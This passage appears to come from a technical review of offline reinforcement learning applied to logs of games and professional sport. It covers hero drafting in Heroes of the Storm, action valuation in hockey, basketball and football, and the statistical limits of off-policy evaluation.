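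Work on shooters is slightly more relevant. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) infers a reward function from about 30 clips of five *Counter-Strike 2* professionals, but uses it to scout players rather than to play the game. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment to Facilitate Strategic Multi-Agent Planning Research* (2025) uses human matches to build a simulator and describes offline learning for team strategy as relatively unexplored.

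In the draft before a *Heroes of the Storm* match, two teams of five take turns to ban six heroes and pick ten from a pool of 90. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.94 million drafts from ranked human matches. Its value network predicts the winner from the draft alone and is right about 57% of the time. A search program then uses the network to choose heroes.

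The program's search often produced teams with hero combinations that were rare in the log. In 63% of its teams, some trio of heroes had appeared together in fewer than 25 of the 3.73 million logged teams, compared with 5% of human teams. One trio that had appeared 13 times in the log was in 22% of the program's teams.

Segan and colleagues then checked the value network against 260,539 later human matches. They calculated how far the network's predicted win probability for each team was above or below what its heroes' individual strengths implied. About 92% of that predicted difference appeared in the results for rare teams and 87% for common ones, and the predictions were not measurably worse for rare teams. If the network predicted an extra three points of win probability, the real gain would be roughly 2.8 points for a rare team and 2.6 for a common one.

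Among the tenth of human teams with the largest predicted benefit from their combination of heroes, the network overestimated win rates by about 1.4 percentage points, for rare and common teams alike. This is another example of the bias of the maximum, and avoiding rare teams would not remove it.

People chose all the teams in this check, and they may pick a rare trio because they know how to play it. The same trio could do worse when played by people following a program's advice. Very rare teams may also differ from the rest, since the separate models the researchers used as judges overestimated the rarest 1% of human teams by four points.

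Segan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the matches and used it to generate simulated worlds in which every team has a known value, so that they could test teams nobody had played. In the table, the "floor" forbids picks that create a trio seen fewer than 25 times, unless no other pick is possible. The last column compares each method's true win probability with that of the unrestricted program trained by search.

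| Method | Teams with a rare trio | Difference in simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by search, no floor | 63% | 0 |
| Floor added during play | 0.8% | −2.6 points |
| Floor during training and play | 0.3% | 0.0 points |
| CQL | 14% | −19.4 points |
| IQL | 23% | −18.6 points |

The search lost about 1.6 points because of errors in the value network, less than the loss from adding the floor only during play. A program trained with the floor learned to make good choices within it and lost nothing on average. CQL and IQL stayed much closer to human drafts but were far weaker. Segan and colleagues point out that a penalty for unusual behaviour cannot distinguish a bad team from a good one that few people have tried.

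The results from the simulated worlds depend on the statistical model being roughly right, and they were less certain for teams that the search chose than for human teams.

Drafting also avoids some of the conditions that make offline learning fail. A draft takes only 16 decisions, while errors in a match can build up over thousands. The network learns from final results without bootstrapping, and the search scores only completed drafts. The rare teams it produces are usually close to familiar ones, and only one of 17,200 teams contained a trio absent from the log.

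The search also assumes that opponents will draft like a model trained to imitate human drafters, so the results do not show how well its choices would work once people learned to counter them. Segan and colleagues have begun collecting results from real matches played with recommended teams.

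## Logs of professional sport, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have used large logs of professional matches to estimate action values in ice hockey, basketball and football. No simulator can replay a real match from the 63rd minute with a different pass, so a recommendation to a footballer may never be tested. A policy trained on Hokoff's logs, by contrast, can play test matches.

The logs come in two forms. Event data list actions near the ball, such as passes, shots and tackles. Tracking data give the positions of the players and the ball, often 25 times a second. Neither records what a player intended or what the coach asked for.

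### Valuing what players did

Liu and Schulte (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation*, used 3.4 million events from 1,140 games in one season of the NHL, the North American professional league. Their network estimates the probability that each team will score the next goal, given the play so far and the current action, which is one of 13 types. Its training target is

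g + Q(s′, a′)

where g is 1 if the team scores at that step and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action in the log. This method is called *Sarsa*, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. As described earlier, such a target keeps untested actions out but values only the logged behaviour. Liu and Schulte accordingly present the work as prediction, not as a search for better play.

A player's credit for an action is the resulting change in the team's scoring chance. If a pass raises that chance from 40% to 45%, the passer gets 0.05. A player's rating is the sum of these credits over the season. There are no true ratings to compare it with, so Liu and Schulte checked it against other measures of success. It correlated at 0.93 with points (goals plus assists) and at 0.76 with the value of new contracts for the 2017–18 season.

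The rating therefore identifies players whom the league already considers good, but this is weak evidence that the values of single actions are right. The rating is a sum, so it can grow with playing time, and its correlation with time on the ice was 0.84. It also correlated with penalty minutes, at 0.41, although penalties hurt the team. The network's inputs also include whether the action succeeded, which a player does not know when choosing it.

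### Looking for a better defence

In basketball, a *double team* is two defenders guarding the player with the ball, which leaves another attacker open. In *The Advantage of Doubling*, Wang, Fox and colleagues (2018) studied tracking data from 643,147 NBA possessions. To keep the attacking team constant, they trained their learner only on the 22,695 possessions in which the Cleveland Cavaliers attacked. Each second, the defence either stays as it is or double-teams, leaving open an attacker in one of 19 areas of the court. The reward is minus the number of points conceded.

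Wang and colleagues, unlike Liu and Schulte, used Q-learning, so the target contains the highest value among the feasible next actions. They used double Q-learning to reduce the resulting upward bias, but the average estimates for held-out possessions were still mostly between −1 and 0, while the average reward was about −1.4. The estimates should be somewhat higher than the actual results, because they are calculated for the best possible defence from then on. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the upward bias, but it is impossible to tell from the log how much of the gap is error and how much is real room for improvement.

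The learned policy used a double team in 90.6% of possessions. Wang and colleagues point out that 19 of the 20 actions are double teams. At any moment, though, the defence has at most five options, which are no double team or one of four double teams that each leave a different attacker open. If all five were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of the same size, a double team would look best 80% of the time.

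The researchers then allowed a double team only if its value was at least 0.2 points higher than the alternative's. This reduced the policy's double-team rate to 29.3%, close to the 33.9% they observed when they counted double teams second by second. How often the policy recommends doubling therefore depends heavily on a threshold the researchers chose.

They compared the values with the points conceded in 4,482 held-out possessions. The correlation was −0.08, which is unlikely to be due to chance but explains less than 1% of the variation. The comparison covers only actions that the defenders took, so it doesn't show whether the recommended ones would have worked better.

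### Changing how possessions end

Rahimian, Oroojlooy and Toka (2021), in *Towards Optimized Actions in Critical Situations of Soccer Games*, tried to improve on the decisions made in 104 European football matches. They considered four ways a possession can end: a shot, a ball sent out of play, a foul, or an "error", such as a bad pass or a successful tackle by an opponent. The reward for a shot is its estimated probability of producing a goal. For any other ending, the reward is the change in that probability if the team keeps the ball, and −0.1 if it does not.

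Their method neither bootstraps from the next logged action nor takes a maximum. It makes each logged action more or less likely in proportion to

(p/q) × return

where p is the action's probability under the new policy, q is its estimated probability under the players' behaviour, and the return comes from the rewards that followed in the log. The next action matters only through those rewards.

Using off-policy evaluation (explained later in this section), Rahimian and colleagues estimated an average reward of about 0.45 for the new policy and −0.1 for the players. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because they trained and evaluated the policy on the same 104 matches and the rewards depend on predictive models. The policy can also raise its score by choosing "error" less often, although errors include being tackled, which a player can't just choose to avoid. An average of 0.45 over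 all situations is also hard to believe when a missed scoring opportunity is worth 0.4 in one of the paper's examples.

### Players without the ball

A footballer spends about 87 of a match's 90 minutes without the ball. *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players* (Nakahara, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates values for all ten outfield players of the attacking team. It uses event and tracking data from 54 matches in the J1 League, Japan's top division. Each player has 14 possible actions, including passing, shooting and moving in eight directions. The rewards come at the end of an attack and depend on goals scored, goals conceded immediately afterwards, and the ball's final position.

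Each player's value target uses that player's next action in the log, as in the hockey study. These targets give little information about moves that players did not make, so Nakahara and colleagues added a term to the loss that raises the value of the logged action relative to the alternatives. The term has the same form as CQL's penalty, but the researchers introduced it to learn from professionals, who they assume choose better than at random.

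The term can change which action looks best. In one example, a player passed to a teammate with more space to shoot. The model with the term gave the pass the highest value, while the model without it gave the pass a small value. Nakahara and colleagues say that it cannot be determined from the data which model is better in practice.

They also compared the average values of 14 players with other measures. The correlation with goals scored over the season was −0.76, which they attribute to the method favouring defenders who make many passes. That may be right, but Liu and Schulte took a positive correlation with goals as support for their rating, and the correlation is a weak test if either sign can count as support.

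### Twenty-two players in one game

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) treats each possession as a game between all 22 players. The study used event and tracking data from 95 J1 League matches, with 50 for training, 5 for choosing settings and 40 for testing. The data contained 10,308 possessions, or about 43 hours of play.

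Their formulation is inspired by *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium that holds from every state of the game and in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state. A player with the ball can pass, play a through pass, shoot, cross or dribble. The other attackers can move in eight directions or stay still, and defenders can also take a defensive action such as a tackle.

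The method splits each action value into three expected future totals, each with its own weight:

- the value of shots, with a weight of 1
- a term for possessions that end without a shot outside the attacking third of the pitch, with a weight of −0.5
- the time the ball spends in the attacking third, with a weight of 0.2

This lets an analyst see why an action has a high value and change the weights without retraining. In one situation, raising the third weight from 0.2 to 1 changed the best move from backward-right to forward-right.

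The researchers set the weights by hand, and the third weight has a surprisingly large effect. The model works in steps of a tenth of a second, and the formula gives every attacker 0.2 for each step that the ball is in the attacking third. One second there is worth 2, while a shot is worth at most 1 because its value is a probability. The published values may therefore reflect keeping the ball near the opponent's goal more than creating good shots.

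Ide and colleagues compared their game-based method with an independent one, which learns each player's values without the game formulation. Both used the same description of the match, including pressure from opponents, open space and passing options. The independent method gave moving forward the highest value in 99.21% of the off-ball states evaluated. With the game-based method, no direction had the highest value in more than 17.63% of those states.

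Always running forward is clearly poor advice, so the first figure shows a problem. But the second figure does not show that the new rankings are correct. A program that ranked the nine off-ball actions at random would put each one first about 11% of the time, which would look even more varied.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of treating football as a game. As Ide and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods differ in their networks, rewards, objectives and training. They use the same kind of target, however. The game-based method trains its three totals towards

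z + h(s′, a′)

where z contains the three current reward features, h contains the estimated future totals, and a′ is the same player's next action in the log. The independent baseline, from Ide, Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis*, also uses Sarsa with observed next actions. In both methods, the other players affect the target only through the recorded match.

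The 2026 method estimates what happens if everyone continues to play as in the log, and picks the highest-valued action only after training. It therefore computes no equilibrium, as its developers say. It does not work out how defenders would respond to a different run, or check whether any player could gain by changing strategy. Picking the action after training keeps untested actions out of the training targets, as in one-step improvement, but the final ranking can still place first a move whose value the network has only extrapolated.

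The other checks are also inconclusive. One measures how closely each value matches its training target, but a value can match its target and still be wrong. Another compares each team's average value with its *expected goals*, the number of goals its shots would normally produce. Across 20 teams, the correlation was −0.37 for the independent method and 0.29 for the game-based one. With so few teams, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

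The model's values look sensible in some examples. When a teammate had already run into the space ahead, the model rated a supporting position above another forward run. But Ide and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations, and they warn against relying on the values for defenders because the inputs omit information such as the shape of the defensive line.

### Estimating the results of a policy nobody followed

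*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a target policy would do from a log that a different policy made. The most direct method is *importance sampling*, which reweights the log much as offline fictitious self-play does. For n logged matches, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

where Gᵢ is the return in match i. The weight wᵢ is the product, over every decision in the match, of

π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Here π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy.

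With correct probabilities and full coverage, the estimate is right on average, but it can require many matches because the ratios multiply across decisions. Suppose a player chose between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chooses one of them 60% of the time. The ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and their average square is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. If decisions are independent, the average squared weight is 1.04 raised to the power of the total number of decisions by all players. This is roughly the number of logged matches needed to provide as much information as one match played with the target policy.

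| Decisions per player | One player | Five players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 7 | 51 |
| 100 | 51 | 330 million | 10¹⁷ |

The same small change in policy applies throughout the table. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of importance sampling, and of a common variant called *weighted importance sampling*, can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the variance also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

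Several methods can reduce the variance, but each has a drawback in sport. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights a reward only by the decisions made before it. This helps little when the only reward is a goal at the end of a long attack. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that it does not always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the long product with an estimate of how much more often the target policy would visit each state than the logged players did. This works only if the log covers the states the target policy would visit.

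*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) handles large numbers of agents by assuming that each agent's reward depends only on that agent and its neighbours. This assumption may not hold in football, where a long pass can quickly make a distant player important.

Importance sampling also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which nobody knows for human players. Wang and colleagues did not use off-policy evaluation for this reason. Murphy notes that one can estimate the probabilities from the log, as Rahimian and colleagues did, but the estimation errors also multiply across decisions. If each ratio were 5% too high, the weight after 100 decisions would be about 130 times too large. Better estimates also would not correct for a hidden confounder, such as a coach's instruction.

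### Using a learned value as the judge

*Fitted evaluation* avoids the product of ratios. It trains a value network towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the target policy would choose next. That action may be missing from the log, so the evaluation can inherit the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues found in learning.

The error can also grow with each round of training. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) shows that it can grow exponentially unless the distributional shift is small or the network can represent the result of every update. Training the evaluator on separate data from the same behaviour policy does not remove the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this and still found that evaluation became unreliable when the learned policy moved too far from the logged behaviour.

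*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to the states and actions the target policy would visit. In one simulated test, this weighting reduced the average error by 14.2%, from 6.0 to 5.1.

*Doubly robust* evaluation, which Rahimian and colleagues also used, starts with a value model's estimate and corrects its errors with importance weights. A good model needs less correction, which reduces the variance. The combined estimate can still be poor if the model is poor and the weights are unreliable.

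In *PLAYBEST*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on NBA tracking data to generate the movements of ten players and the ball. A value network, trained on the results of real possessions, steered the model towards plays with higher predicted returns and also scored the generated plays.

| Plays | Average estimated return per possession |
|---|---|
| Real possessions | 0.04 |
| CQL | 0.10 |
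| PlayBest, guidance strength 0.1 | 0.45 |
| PlayBest, guidance strength 1 | 3.09 |
| PlayBest, guidance strength 10 | 10.81 |

A three-point basket earned a reward of 3, so an average reward of 10.81 is not credible. With the two strongest settings, the ball moved as though an invisible player were pushing it towards the basket. A plausible-looking run with an inflated value would be much harder to notice than a ball that defies physics.

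### Comparing actions that players often take

An analyst can draw firmer conclusions when players have often made different choices in similar situations. The review *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a study of *crosses*, passes from the side of a football pitch towards the area in front of the goal. The study matched situations by *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a player would cross, and compared outcomes with and without a cross. In the situations where players chose to cross, crossing increased shooting opportunities on average. This supports their decisions but does not show that players who chose not to cross should have done so.

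Simpler decisions are also easier for a log to cover. The same review describes a model of American football in which the state is the down (the number of the current attempt), the yards needed for a first down and the distance to the goal line, and the only actions are running and passing. A log can contain many examples of both actions in most common states, although the model ignores differences between teams.

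Comparing even common actions can require a lot of data. Suppose footballers in similar positions shot 400 times and kept the ball 600 times, and the attack led to a goal in 10% of cases when they shot and 8% when they kept the ball. The standard error of this two-point difference is about 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many examples, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

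When one choice is rare, researchers have to add assumptions. *Should They Shoot?* (2026) assumes that professionals shoot more often when shooting helps, and uses their choices to guide its estimates where comparable examples are scarce. This may make the estimates more stable, but it also makes professionals' mistakes in those situations harder to detect.

Another approach is to generate the missing alternatives. *Monte Carlo Pass Search* (2026) compares real passes with similar generated ones. *Evaluating Movement Initiation Timing in Ultimate Frisbee via Temporal Counterfactuals* (2025) warns that such models inherit the biases of their training data and may capture correlation instead of causation when data are sparse.

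The questions easiest to answer from logs concern a modest change to one common decision. If players shoot in 20% of similar situations, an analyst might ask what would happen if they shot in 30%. The importance ratios are 1.5 for a shot and 0.875 for any other choice, so 1,000 logged situations provide about as much information as 940 under the new policy. The analyst must still assume that the log records the main reasons for shooting and that defenders would not move closer to block the shots.
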